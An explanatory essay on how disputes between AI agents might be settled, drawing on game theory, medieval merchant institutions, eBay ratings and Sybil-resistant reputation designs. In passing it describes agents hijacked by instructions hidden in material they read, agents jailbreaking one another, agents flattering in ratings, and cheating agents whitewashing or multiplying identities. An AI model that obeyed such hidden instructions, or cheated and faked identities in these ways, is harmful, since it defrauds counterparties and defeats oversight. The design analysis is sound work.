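# Institutional mechanisms for resolving disputes between AI agents

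## What a dispute between AI agents is and how it might be settled

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks for people and organisations with little step-by-step supervision, and they have begun to buy from, sell to and work for one another. These dealings can go wrong in the same ways as dealings between people. Goods may not arrive, work may be poor, or the parties may disagree about what they agreed to. People handle these problems with institutions such as courts, arbitrators, credit records and deposits, and researchers have proposed versions of most of them for AI agents. But these institutions developed for people, who act slowly, can be identified, and have property and liberty to lose. It is far from obvious that they work for software with none of these traits.

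Most AI agents today run on a language model, a system that learns from large amounts of text to produce more of it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents from chatbots, which deal only with their users, and from traditional software, which needs exact instructions. An agent can adapt to a loosely worded request and act on the world beyond its user, for instance on a flight-booking website. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal. A dispute arises when one agent, or its principal, makes a claim that the other side rejects. Agents are not legal entities, so a claim against one has to become a claim against a person or company before a court can hear it.

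### The kinds of dispute

A small transaction will serve as a running example. A buyer agent pays a seller agent $20 to clean 10,000 address records so that at least 98% of them are valid. The cleaned file is worth $30 to the buyer, and the work costs the seller $12. If all goes well, the buyer gains $10 and the seller gains $8.

The simplest problem is non-delivery, where the buyer pays but receives no file. It is usually easy to establish whether the file arrived.

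Poor quality is harder to establish. A 98% standard allows 200 bad records in 10,000, and the buyer is unlikely to check every record, because checking is much of the work it paid for. Suppose it tests 100 records at random. If the file just meets the standard, about one test in seven will find four or more bad records. If the file is only 96% valid, with twice the permitted errors, nearly a quarter of tests will find two or fewer. Two agents can therefore both report their tests truthfully and still disagree about whether the seller did its job.

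In a dispute over authority, the seller delivers a good file, but the buyer's principal answers that its agent had no permission to order one. According to Chan and colleagues, this could happen because an agent misreads its user's preferences and commits funds to something the user does not support, or because an attacker hijacks the agent with instructions hidden in material it reads. They suggest "identity binding", a verified link between an agent and a legal person, as evidence that the agent did contract for a particular principal. The link does not show what the principal allowed, so they also propose certificates that state, among other things, how much autonomy an agent has.

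Agents can also disagree about what a term means, even when neither has cheated. The seller reads "valid" as "correctly formatted" and the buyer reads it as "mail sent here will arrive". Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, ran a driving simulation showing that such a failure can happen without ill will. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on the American convention of pulling right for emergency vehicles, and another on an Indian convention of pulling left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. Agents with time to talk could define "valid" before they start, but only if one of them realizes that the word needs defining.

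Agents can also come into conflict without a contract between them, when both want the same resource. Hammond and colleagues imagine an assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town within minutes and later cancels all but one. Other diners find nothing free, though no one has broken a promise to them. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, describe a driver who blocks a lane while waiting for a parking space. The driver would let the cars behind pass if they could credibly promise not to take the space. Hammond and colleagues cite GovSim, a 2024 test in which 15 models managed a shared fishery, a common pasture and industrial pollution, as evidence that language models handle such situations badly. Even the best models kept the resource from collapse in only 54% of runs. Those models are two years old, so the figure may well have changed. Whatever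 the figure is now, an adjudicator has no agreement to consult in these disputes, so someone must first write a rule about who gets what.

### Why a bargain that suits both sides can fail

The prisoner's dilemma is a standard model of this difficulty in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Two players each choose whether to keep a bargain or cheat, without seeing the other's choice. The table shows the usual payoffs beside what the same choices would bring in the address-cleaning case if neither side could see the other's move.

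| Buyer | Seller | Usual payoffs (buyer, seller) | Address-cleaning case (buyer, seller) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays | Cleans the file | 2, 2 | +$10, +$8 |
| Pays | Does nothing | 0, 3 | −$20, +$20 |
| Does not pay | Cleans the file | 3, 0 | +$30, −$12 |
| Does not pay | Does nothing | 1, 1 | $0, $0 |

Cheating brings the seller 3 instead of 2 if the buyer pays, and 1 instead of 0 if the buyer does not. The buyer's payoffs follow the same pattern. Each side therefore does better by cheating whatever the other does, so both end with 1 when they could have had 2. Game theorists call this outcome an equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Mutual honesty is not an equilibrium here, because either player could get 3 instead of 2 by cheating.

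In the actual transaction the buyer pays first, but the outcome is the same. Once paid, a seller that expects no further business earns $20 if it disappears and $8 if it does the work. A buyer that can foresee this won't pay, so the two lose the $18 of value that the cleaned file would have created.

Hammond and colleagues argue that even agents that serve their principals perfectly will come into conflict if the principals' interests diverge. Agents often run on the same underlying model, which might help them resolve such conflicts. Some decision theorists hold that a player facing a near-copy of itself should cooperate, because the copy will probably make the same choice. But this reasoning applies only if the agents know they are alike, and in a market open to any agent they have no assurance of that.

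### Deciding who is right and making the decision count

Adjudication is deciding who is right in a dispute. Enforcement is making the decision take effect, for example by moving money or excluding the loser. People confuse the two because courts do both, but one can fail while the other works. An adjudicator may correctly find that the address file was only 96% valid and order a refund, but the buyer won't get it if the seller has emptied its account and disappeared. Conversely, a program that pays out $20 as soon as any file arrives enforces payment but doesn't adjudicate, because it never checks whether the file is valid.

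Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, proposes that agents rely on smart contracts, programs that hold and move funds by fixed rules on a blockchain, a ledger kept jointly by many computers. The hiring agent deposits its payment, the working agent submits a cryptographic proof that it completed the computation, and the contract checks the proof and pays. Xu concludes that one program can be the agreement, the holder of the money and the court. This is right for tasks with a checkable proof, but Chan and colleagues observe that many agreements depend on facts in the physical world, and that a smart contract is no use without a reliable digital connection to those facts. In the address file example, whether mail reaches a given address is such a fact, so the program handles enforcement but leaves most of the adjudication undone.

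### Five institutions

A reputation system records how past dealings went and shows the record to future partners. The seller that vanishes with $20 makes $12 more than its honest profit, so the threat of a bad record deters it only if it would lose future business worth more than $12. Hammond and colleagues regard reputation as critically important wherever parties are more or less anonymous, as in online marketplaces, and think unique identifiers for agents would make it possible. They caution that an agent could also build a reputation for carrying out its threats.

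Enforceable contracts change the payoffs directly. A penalty of 2 for cheating reduces the cheater's payoff in the table from 3 to 1, which makes honesty the better choice for both sides. The contract may be a legal one, enforced by a court, or a smart contract. Chan and colleagues favour smart contracts in the short term, partly because legal contracts rely on threats of action in the physical world, and nobody knows how reliably language models respond to such threats.

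Game theorists use the word "mediator" for a third party that players may let choose their actions, under a rule that is public. For example, the mediator might keep the bargain for both sides if both delegate to it, but cheat on behalf of the one that delegates if the other does not. A seller that stays out in order to cheat then faces a buyer whose mediator also cheats, and the seller gets a payoff of 1 instead of the 2 it could have had. In everyday English, a mediator is a neutral person who helps the parties reach a voluntary settlement, a role more clearly called "conciliator". A conciliator usually arrives after the dispute has started and cannot force either side to do anything, whereas a game-theoretic mediator acts on behalf of the players that delegate to it.

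In escrow, the buyer gives the $20 to a third party or a program, which releases it once the agreed conditions are met. This prevents the seller from taking the money without delivering the file, and the buyer from taking the file without paying. A bond is a related device in which a party deposits money that it forfeits if the decision goes against it. Neither device determines whether the file was good enough, so both usually need someone to judge that.

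The party that settles a dispute is often an arbitrator, a private third party whose decision the disputants agreed in advance to accept. The arbitrator can be a person, a panel or a language model. Chan and colleagues outline such an arrangement for jailbreaking, a danger specific to AI in which an agent is manipulated into ignoring its safeguards. Two users let their agents trade on the condition that the transaction is void if an independent third party, possibly an automatic monitor, finds that one agent jailbroke the other.

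### Where the idea came from

Computer scientists were designing institutions for software long before language models. Carles Sierra and Pablo Noriega published *Institucions electròniques* (Catalan for "electronic institutions") in 1998. Esteva, Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues, including Sierra, worked on specifying the idea formally in *On the Formal Specification of Electronic Institutions* (2001). These institutions were meant for open systems, where different people write the agents in different programming languages and for different purposes. *Communicating Open Systems*, by d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues, adopts the economist Douglass North's view of institutions as the rules of the game in a society and treats electronic institutions as their computational counterpart.

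Their favourite model was the fish auction. Noriega, in *Regulating Virtual Interactions*, describes the one at Blanes in Catalonia, where an auction house handles sales between the boats and the buyers. It admits only bidders with enough credit and labels each box with weight, variety and quality. It then calls out falling prices until a buyer says "mine", and takes payment before the fish leaves the building. In the electronic institutions that grew from this example, each agent sends its messages through a "governor", a program the institution controls. The governor blocks any message the rules do not allow, so improper bids never reach the auction and no one has to punish them.

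Even in this tame setting, the auction had to be adapted for software agents. Noriega reports that the clock needed adjusting because the agents react so fast. Two agents with the same buying strategy could also keep making identical bids and lock up the auction unless the designers added a rule for breaking ties. The governors could police what agents said, but whether the label matched the fish depended on people at the port. For contracts between firms, Noriega thought that a system would have to detect violations, assign blame and take corrective action, but left open whether software should do all of this or only provide a fair procedure.

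Other multi-agent researchers worked on that procedure. By 2008 they had written formal rules for alternative dispute resolution (settlement outside the courts) in "virtual organisations", which are alliances of independent firms that work together over a network. They assessed their design against principles for jury trials. Carneiro and colleagues later found that conflicts were frequent in such alliances but that tools for settling them internally were very scarce.

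Dafoe and colleagues revived the subject in 2020 under the name "cooperative AI". They said AI research should work on credible commitments and institutions, among other things, as well as understanding and communication. In 2025, Hammond and colleagues approached the subject in terms of risk. They distinguish miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to work together; conflict, where agents with different goals miss an outcome that would have left some better off and none worse off; and collusion, where agents cooperate when they should not. Conflict includes legal disputes, wars and exhausted fisheries. The same year, Chan and colleagues asked which shared systems outside the agents would help, as traffic lights help drivers however they were trained.

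### What strains institutions made for people

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes legal scholar Noam Kolt's argument that the main legal mechanisms for governing human agents have no simple analogues for AI agents. Several properties of the software explain this.

Speed is one obstacle to having people settle these disputes. A seller agent that produces a file every minute can deliver 1,440 faulty ones in a day, before a human arbitrator has finished reviewing the first. The volume of tasks adds to the problem. Xu envisages single agents performing millions of tasks a day, each worth a fraction of a cent. This is a projection by an advocate of a new payment system, not a measurement, but far fewer tasks would still overwhelm any procedure that requires a person's attention.

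Identities are also easy to create. Xu considers it an advantage of blockchains that an agent can create its own identity as soon as it starts running, without anyone's permission. This also allows Sybil attacks, in which one actor poses as many, and whitewashing, in which an actor abandons an identity with a bad reputation and returns under a new one. Chan and colleagues compare the danger to a fraud on Spotify, in which one person generated songs by machine and set up multiple fake accounts to stream them.

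Because AI agents can be copied, it can be unclear whether a record of conduct describes an agent or only one copy of it. Chan and colleagues distinguish an agent from an "agent instance", one running copy with its own user, tools and history. Two instances of the same agent may behave quite differently, so the good record of one is weak evidence about the other. Copying can also be useful, since Hammond and colleagues note that a prospective partner could run an agent's code on test cases before dealing with it, which no one can do with a human merchant. So far this is mostly theory.

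Finally, an agent has no body and, by default, no assets. Xu writes that nobody can shame it into compliance or imprison it, and that a fine means little to it. Xu would instead have agents stake their reputations as collateral, which works only to the extent that it is hard for an agent to start again under another name. The problem depends largely on Xu's premise that agents should operate with no human sponsor. If an agent has a principal that others can find, there is someone with money to pay a judgment. Chan and colleagues would preserve this option through identity binding, keeping the principal's name private until, for instance, legal action requires its release. They concede that this means collecting personal data that may leak, and that less anonymity can deter whistleblowers.

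Someone would also have to run the registers and procedures. Kolt sees an opportunity for policymakers and AI companies to build such infrastructure while the technology is young. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues against letting the companies own or operate it, because they would have a conflict of interest.

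## How merchants and online marketplaces settled disputes without courts

Medieval merchants also faced sellers who took the money and disappeared. At the fairs of Champagne, in what is now north-eastern France, traders brought samples, sold more than they had brought and promised to deliver the rest later. A buyer who received poor cloth had a claim against someone who might never come back. Proposals for AI agents borrow heavily from how merchants, and later online marketplaces, handled this problem, so it matters how well those methods worked and what they depended on.

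### A judge who keeps a list

Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, asked how a judge with no police behind him could keep merchants honest. They model each deal as a prisoner's dilemma in which an honest deal earns each side 1 and cheating an honest partner earns α, which is more than 1. No two traders ever meet twice, and nobody knows what a partner did before. Under those conditions everyone cheats. A boycott of cheats would solve the problem if traders knew whom to boycott, but in a large community it costs too much for everyone to follow everyone else's dealings. The judge supplies just enough of that information:

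1. Before a deal, each trader pays the judge a fee, Q, to ask whether the partner has an unpaid judgment.
2. The two trade honestly if both have asked and both have clean records. Otherwise they do not trade.
3. A trader whose partner cheats can appeal to the judge at a cost, C, but only after having paid for the query in step 1.
4. The judge, who in the basic model never errs, awards damages, J, against the cheat.
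5. The cheat pays or refuses. Nobody can force him.
6. The judge enters any unpaid judgment on a permanent record, and future partners who ask will hear of it.

A trader who refuses to pay a judgment keeps his money but loses all his future trade, so he pays as long as the judgment costs him less than that trade is worth. The victim can therefore expect to collect, and appeals whenever the award exceeds the cost of appealing. Since the victim will appeal, cheating is worthwhile only if it brings in more than the judgment takes away. Querying a partner's record is worth the fee because a trader who skips it cannot appeal, which leaves his partner free to cheat him. These checks mostly benefit other traders, by putting cheats out of business, and few people would pay for that alone. Milgrom and colleagues therefore tie them to the right to appeal, which each trader wants for himself.

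In the address-cleaning case, suppose the judge charges each side $1 per query and orders a seller that vanished to refund the $20. An honest deal is then worth $7 to the seller, so it will pay the refund only if it expects at least three more deals. The general condition is

(1 − Q) × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ the larger of α − 1 and f(C)

where δ is the weight a trader gives the next deal relative to the present one, and f is what it costs to hand over a given sum, including any loss on the way. On the left is the value of future trade. The judgment has to be smaller than that, or the cheat won't pay it, but large enough to cancel the gain from cheating and to make an appeal worthwhile.

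The scheme can work even when cheating is very profitable and the system is expensive to use. In one of the paper's examples, cheating brings in seven times the profit of an honest deal, a query costs a third of that profit, an appeal costs three times the profit, and half of any payment is lost in transfer. Traders still stay honest if δ is 0.9, but only just, because the extra gain from cheating, the cost of the judgment and the value of all future trade are each about six times the profit of an honest deal.

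A judge who controls the record can abuse it, for instance by threatening to report a false debt unless an honest trader pays a bribe. Milgrom and colleagues describe an equilibrium in which such threats fail. A trader who pays once will face a demand at every later deal for everything he could make from it, so he refuses the first demand and goes without that day's deal. The judge loses a fee and gains nothing. The trader will refuse only if that is worth more to him than paying the bribe, then cheating his next partner and leaving the trade for good. His future business must therefore be worth more than the basic scheme requires, by the value of one honest deal. None of the paper's three numerical examples meets this condition. Milgrom and colleagues thought it even harder to stop a cheat from bribing the judge to hide a real debt, and they did not solve that problem. Whoever ran a reputation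 register for AI agents would face the same temptations.

### Were the judges private?

The model shows that such a scheme could work, but the evidence that Champagne worked this way is much weaker. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, find that the supposedly private judges were "fair-wardens", officials appointed by the counts of Champagne. By the 1260s the wardens could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people. Litigants could appeal to higher courts, as the city of Milan did in 1296 against a ban from the fairs. Town and church courts competed with the wardens for merchants' cases, which gave all of them a reason to judge fairly.

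Exclusion was a real sanction at the fairs, but the ruler imposed it, sometimes on whole towns. When men from Piacenza kidnapped and robbed merchants on their way to Champagne in 1242–3, the count threatened to ban every Piacenzan merchant unless the victims received compensation. The fairs also depended on the ruler's good behaviour. The French crown took over in 1285 and later began seizing Flemish merchants' goods and extorting money from Italians. Tax revenue from five of the six fairs fell from 8,383 livres in 1296 to 1,760 around 1310.

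Milgrom and colleagues acknowledged that a judge might be a local official and that the fairs locked up cheats they caught, but they wanted to explain why a merchant would pay once he was out of reach. Edwards and Ogilvie reply that merchants were often still within reach, because creditors pursued debts from the fairs through the courts of the debtor's home city. Truth on the Market's *'The Law Merchant,' by Milgrom, North, & Weingast* adds that some research doubts whether the law merchant ever existed as a legal code. Anyone who cites the fairs as proof that AI agents can do without courts is relying on the model rather than on the history of the fairs.

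### The Maghribi traders

The economic historian Avner Greif proposed a different example, the Maghribi traders, in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989). They were Jewish merchants with roots in North Africa who traded across the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. Many of their letters survive in the Cairo Geniza, a store of old papers in a synagogue. A Maghribi merchant would send goods to an agent overseas and had to take the agent's word for what they sold for. *The Maghribi traders* (Greif, 2012) argues that agents stayed honest because an agent who cheated one merchant would lose the business of the whole group.

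Greif argues that even a merchant who had lost nothing would turn away a capable agent who had cheated others. An agent whom others already shun has less to lose by cheating again, which makes him a worse risk for everyone. Each merchant therefore avoids him out of self-interest, and no one has to organise the boycott.

The letters show how traders treated people accused of cheating. Other traders believed that Abūn ben Sadaqa had embezzled a Maghribi's money, and he complained that his correspondents were ashamed to receive his letters. When a merchant in Egypt accused Yaḥyā ben Mūsā, his agent in Tunisia, of keeping the proceeds of a sale, people who owed Yaḥyā money held it back. The merchant had already appealed to a court several times without result, and he threatened to publicise the affair to Jewish communities "in east and west".

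Abūn's case also shows that a reputation system without a reliable adjudicator can punish an honest agent. The boycott began before anyone had established the facts. The historian Jessica Goldberg, whom Greif quotes, found that Abūn managed to clear his name but still struggled afterwards to keep or find associates.

Edwards and Ogilvie, in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, argue that none of Greif's examples shows that a coalition existed, and that the traders used the formal legal system to enforce agreements with their agents. Greif replies that he never denied the Maghribis used courts, and that the question is how much the courts did to keep agents honest. By his count, his critics' references contain at most four court disputes between Maghribis over agency in total. He also examined a collection of 745 documents and found at most six court records that might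 concern such disputes. His critics respond that papers from Muslim courts, written in Arabic script, were less likely to end up in the Geniza. Greif points out that many papers in Arabic script did, including records of lawsuits on other subjects.

The number of lawsuits can't show whether the court or reputation kept the Maghribi traders' agents honest. Greif concedes that a small number could mean either that the court deterred cheating or that it was too weak to be worth using. His better evidence is indirect. The Jewish court had no means of its own to make an agent stand trial or to check his accounts, and commercial cases could take years. The traders also behaved as if their reputation in the group mattered. About 15% of the content of their letters discusses other traders' conduct. And 71% of the Maghribis who traded repeatedly acted as both merchants and agents, compared with 21%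 in twelfth-century Genoa, where Greif thinks courts mattered more. A merchant who is also an agent has more to lose from a boycott, because others can withhold what they owe him.

Other specialists take positions in between. Goldberg (2011), in *Making Reputation Work*, agrees that the business community as a group helped with enforcement, but not in the way Greif proposed. Bernstein (2019), in *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks*, studied more than 200 of the letters and argues that the network's shape, with tight local clusters linked by a few traders, could have spread news well enough to support trade with little use of public courts. Even Edwards and Ogilvie accept that some of the traders formed a web of trusted associates that helped to enforce contracts. Reputation therefore probably did much to enforce contracts in this community, whose members knew one another's families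 and birthplaces.

### Diamond dealers

Bernstein's earlier *Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992) describes similar habits in a modern trade. Members of the New York Diamond Dealers Club sold valuable stones on little more than a handshake. They agreed on joining to take disputes with other members to the club's arbitrators instead of a court. Compulsory conciliation came first and resolved most cases. Panels of fellow dealers decided the rest, in private and generally without written reasons.

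The case stayed secret as long as the loser paid. If he did not, the club posted his name and notified other diamond exchanges around the world. This gave him a strong reason to pay quickly and protect his reputation. The practice is close to the list of unpaid judgments in the law merchant model, but here it undoubtedly existed. Dealers judged the cases, and they knew what a stone was worth and what the trade expected, which a generalist judge would have had to learn from experts.

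New York courts would enforce the club's awards, though, so a dealer who was willing to give up his career could still lose his assets. The club also chose its members, many of whom came from families and religious communities that had been in the trade for generations. The arbitration rules alone may therefore not explain the dealers' honesty.

### Ratings on eBay

Online marketplaces lacked such communities. On eBay, strangers traded with each other, often only once, and the main safeguard at first was a public score based on the ratings that buyers and sellers gave each other.

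*The Value of Reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) reports a field experiment that measured what a good score was worth. An established dealer sold matched lots of vintage postcards, one of each pair under his usual name and the other under a new identity. Buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more when he sold under his established name. Earlier studies compared different sellers, so better goods or service could have explained the difference in price. This experiment ruled that out because the same person supplied both lots.

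A premium of that size deters cheating only modestly. On a $20 sale it comes to $1.62, so if a seller cheats for an extra $12 and returns under a new name, the lost premium exceeds the gain only after about eight sales. In a second part of the experiment, one or two negative ratings made no detectable difference to what buyers would pay a new seller. Buyers seem to have rewarded a long record more than they punished a new seller's bad ratings.

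Scores were also inflated. In *Trust Among Strangers in Internet Transactions* (2002), Resnick and Zeckhauser found that buyers left ratings after only about half of sales, and that more than 99% of those ratings were positive. One likely reason is that sellers could wait for the buyer's rating and retaliate if it was negative, so unhappy buyers were better off saying nothing. In 2008 eBay stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings, but Nosko and Tadelis, in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets* (2015), found that the median seller still had a perfect score. They got a more informative measure by dividing a seller's positive ratings by all its sales, which treats silence as a mildly bad sign.

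AI agents could easily repeat this failure. An agent that expects to deal with a seller again, or to be rated in return, has the same reason to rate generously. Software could fill in the missing ratings by rating every transaction, but more ratings do not help if the raters have a motive to flatter.

### Sixty million disputes a year

A rating also doesn't compensate a buyer whose parcel never arrived. Online dispute resolution, the practice of settling disputes through software and electronic messages, developed partly to fill this gap. At first, people did the work. In a 1999 pilot, Ethan Katsh and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts had a human conciliator handle about 200 eBay disputes by email. This method could not have kept up with the volume of disputes on the site, and eBay and its payment company PayPal later built a process in which software did most of the work.

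In the first stage, diagnosis, the buyer chose from a short list of problems, such as an item that never came or one that did not match its description, and the software explained the likely remedies. The buyer and seller then negotiated through structured messages. The buyer might ask for a refund, and the seller might accept, offer part of the money or supply a tracking number. If this failed, either party could ask the company for a decision. Many disputes ended before that point because they came from a late parcel or a misunderstanding that a clear exchange of facts could resolve.

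Colin Rule, who directed online dispute resolution at eBay and PayPal from 2003 to 2011, reports in *Designing a Global Online Dispute Resolution System* (2017) that the system handled more than 60 million disputes a year and resolved about 90% of them without human staff. His account is first-hand, but outsiders have not been able to check it. The 90% figure measures labour saved, not accuracy, and could include cases in which the buyer gave up. The remaining 10% would still have been some six million cases a year for staff to handle.

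The companies could also enforce their decisions. PayPal could take a refund from the seller's balance, and eBay could suspend the account. Buyers who paid by card could also seek a chargeback, in which the bank reverses the payment. Because the European Union's own platform for online disputes, opened in 2016, had no such powers, traders were free to ignore the complaints it passed to them, and most did. The Union closed it in July 2025.

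### What these institutions relied on

| Institution | Stable identity | Repeat business | Costly exclusion | Court in the background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law merchant model | Assumed | With the community, never the same partner | Loss of all future trade | None |
| Champagne fairs in the records | Known merchants from known towns | Six fairs a year | Bans on merchants or whole towns | Princely, town and church courts |
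| Maghribi traders | Family, birthplace and letters | Long careers in one group | Loss of agency work, debts withheld | Jewish and Muslim courts, of disputed importance |
| Diamond Dealers Club | Vetted membership | Constant trade among members | Public notice at exchanges worldwide | New York courts enforce awards |
| eBay and PayPal | Account linked to means of payment | With the site, rarely the same partner | Suspension and loss of rating | Available, but seldom worth the cost |

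A busy AI agent may make more deals in a week than a medieval merchant made in his life, so it can have plenty of future trade to lose. Unlike the earlier traders, it can also look up a record for almost nothing. In the law merchant model, a lower query fee leaves more profit in every honest deal, which gives traders reason to pay larger judgments so that they can keep trading.

Exclusion depends on stable identity, which AI agents lack. The law merchant's judge keeps a permanent record under a name that the trader can never change. If an agent can take a new name for a few cents, it has no reason to pay a $20 judgment, however many deals it expects to make. A court can help only if the agent's principal can be traced. eBay, which comes closest to an agent market in the number of strangers it brings together, relied on a company that could close accounts and take money from sellers' balances.

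## The theory of reputation when a new identity costs little

Economists have shown that when an agent can discard a name as easily as it took one, whether reputation discourages cheating depends on how the gain from cheating once compares with what the cheat has to give up afterwards.

### The value of future trade

The seller of address files gains $12 by disappearing with the payment, but if every buyer hears about this and never deals with it again, it loses $8 on each later trade. A later trade counts for less than a present one, because it may never happen and because money now is worth more than money later. If δ, the discount factor, is again its relative weight, honesty pays when

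8δ + 8δ² + 8δ³ + … = 8δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 12

which holds if δ is at least 0.6. At that value, the seller's future business is worth one and a half honest trades. An agent that trades every minute loses almost nothing by waiting for the next trade, so its δ is roughly the chance that there will be one. A busy agent should clear 0.6 easily.

The condition assumes that cheated buyers always report it. If only half do, the seller expects to lose half as much, and δ has to reach 0.75, or about 0.86 if only a quarter do. Buyers on eBay rated only about half of their purchases, so some correction for unreported cheating is realistic. A seller that expects dozens more trades would still stay honest.

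### Starting again under a new name

Now suppose the seller can whitewash its record at a cost F. If buyers pay newcomers the full price, the seller can cheat, pay F before its next trade and carry on as before. Cheating gains it $12 now and costs it F one trade later, so honesty pays only if

δF ≥ 12

With δ at 0.9, F must be at least $13.33. The condition no longer includes the $8 profits, because the seller can earn them under the new name as well as the old. Future business therefore doesn't deter cheating, however much of it there is.

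Real identities cost far less than $13. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) describes a prototype payment system for AI agents in which registering an agent on the Ethereum blockchain costs roughly 3 to 13 cents at the paper's assumed prices. Either someone has to charge newcomers about a hundred times as much, or buyers have to treat them worse than established sellers.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, asked how much cooperation survives when people can freely change their names. In their model, members of a large population meet in random pairs each round to play a prisoner's dilemma. If both players are honest, each earns 1. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 2 and the honest partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything. Everyone can see what each name has done, but no one can tell a veteran with a new name from a newcomer. Each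 round, some players leave permanently and new ones replace them.

If names were permanent, players could keep each other honest by cheating anyone who had cheated in the previous round. When new names are free, a cheater can avoid this punishment by changing names. The players could instead all cheat forever once anyone cheats, which in theory would deter everyone from cheating first. But one malicious player or one mistyped command would then ruin the market permanently, and in a large market somebody makes a mistake in almost every round.

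A convention that Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues" still works when participants make mistakes. Newcomers deal honestly, and the veterans they meet may cheat them some of the time without losing good standing. A cheat who changes names has to pay the dues again, which makes the old name worth keeping. In the address-cleaning case, buyers might expect an unknown seller to clean its first file for nothing. A seller that changes names then loses $12 on that file instead of earning $8, so the change costs it $20. That is enough to deter cheating if δ is at least 0.6. If δ is 0.9, buyers would need to demand the free file only two times in three.

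Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large population where mistakes are rare but do happen, no arrangement does noticeably better than one in which veterans take from newcomers. Veterans must expect to earn enough more than newcomers that nobody gains by cheating and coming back under a new identity. Having veterans take from newcomers is the least wasteful way to create that gap, because part of what the newcomers lose goes to the veterans. Starting newcomers on small deals is less efficient because it makes them poorer without making anyone richer.

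The loss falls first on honest newcomers. If a tenth of the players leave each round, average earnings are about 95% of what full cooperation would bring. Players who stay recover some of their dues from later arrivals, so their net loss over a whole stay is only about half the profit of one honest deal. That is trivial for a seller planning a thousand deals, but one planning a single deal has no reason to join. How much value the dues destroy depends on their form. Giving a buyer a free address file wastes nothing, because the buyer can use it. When eBay sellers held back a new buyer's goods until the cheque cleared, the delay was useful only as a precaution.

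### When a good record makes cheating more tempting

Friedman and Resnick treat all deals as equal in size. In practice a better record brings more business, and *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) argues that it therefore also gives a seller more to steal. A seller with fifty prepaid orders for address files can take $1,000 at once.

Their model describes an agent's record by two numbers. The level measures how good its ratings are, and the maturity measures how much evidence stands behind them, since a perfect score from three buyers attracts less business than the same score from three thousand. Together they determine the volume of business that customers entrust to the agent. In each period, the agent can work honestly, earning a fee on that volume and choosing how much to spend on quality. Or it can steal a share of the volume, pay any cost of re-entry and continue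 with a damaged or fresh record. It stays honest if

honest profit now + discounted value of the record it keeps ≥ stolen money − re-entry cost + discounted value of the record it restarts with

A better record raises both sides. When records change very slowly and a cheat has to restart from nothing, Gatta and colleagues can say which side rises faster. Write f for the honest fee on a dollar of business and θ for the part of that dollar the agent could steal. Without a stake, a better record strengthens honesty if

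f/(1 − δ) > θ

In other words, earning the fee on a dollar of business in every period from now on must be worth more than stealing what the agent could take from that dollar today. The address-cleaning seller can steal the whole dollar and makes 40 cents on it honestly, so δ must again be above 0.6. If δ is lower, every improvement in a seller's record makes cheating more attractive, and the best-rated sellers may be the most dangerous. All this depends on reputation being slow to rebuild, because an agent that could quickly win back its customers under a new name would lose much less by cheating.

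A bond, or stake, set as a fraction of the business an agent handles can remove the incentive to cheat. In one set of calculations, with θ = 0.7, f = 0.06 and δ = 0.9, cheating was profitable for agents with strong records when there was no stake. As the stake rose towards 30% of volume, cheating became unprofitable for all agents.

But the agent can't use the locked money elsewhere. If locking up a dollar costs more than 1 − δ per period, a larger stake can increase the temptation to cheat for an agent with a lot of business, although in the slow-changing case it never makes an honest agent cheat. Stakes also lower quality, because they make future business less profitable and an honest agent therefore spends less effort on winning it.

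In the model, forcing a cheat to start again under a new identity generally deters cheating better than leaving it with its old, damaged one, because one bad rating has little effect on a long record. If each new rating counts for a tenth of the score, a theft lowers a perfect score only to 0.9. A register for agents would therefore need to count fraud far more heavily than an ordinary bad review. Gatta and colleagues solved the model numerically with parameters they chose and used no market data, so their results explain how these incentives interact but do not predict how often real agents will cheat.

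### Many names at once

A Sybil attacker can also have its many identities praise one another. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) shows that an open network cannot rule out Sybil attacks without a central authority to vouch for identities, except under unrealistic assumptions. The network could make each participant solve a puzzle that uses up computing power, but an actor with a hundred times the minimum power can then pass as a hundred participants. If participants do not all solve their puzzles at the same time, it can pass as any number. Having existing members vouch for new ones also fails once the attacker controls enough members to vouch for its other identities.

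In *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms* (2005), Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman asked more narrowly which ways of calculating reputation from a network of who trusts whom prevent a member from raising its own score by inventing other members. They proved that no useful method can do so if it treats all members alike and uses only the pattern of links. An attacker can build a copy of the entire network out of false identities, and the copy of the most trusted member will score as highly as the original. Methods that measure trust outwards from a particular member can resist the attack. One such method lets each path carry only as much trust as its weakest link allows.

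AgentValve applies this idea to payments. Each link from one agent to another has a capacity, a sum of money that represents how much the first trusts the second. A buyer can pay a seller only if the paths between them have enough free capacity, and the payment reserves that capacity until the buyer gives feedback. If the buyer is satisfied, the system frees the capacity and adds the amount paid to a direct link from buyer to seller. If the buyer complains, the system permanently removes the reserved capacity.

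Suppose honest agents have given a group of cheats two links of $10 each. The cheats can create 10,000 identities that claim to trust one another with millions, but every payment from an honest buyer must still cross one of those two links. Honest buyers can therefore have no more than $20, the price of one address file, at risk at any moment.

Zhang and colleagues tested a prototype on a network of 1,055 participants built from Ethereum transactions made between January and August 2026. They added up to 10,000 false identities behind each of five parts of the network. With the prototype, the money at risk never exceeded the limit. Under two simpler rules, one that counted positive ratings and one that added up reported sales, it rose in proportion to the number of identities. The test confirms that the program behaves as proved, but it is weaker evidence about real attackers, who would look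 for ways around the proof's assumptions.

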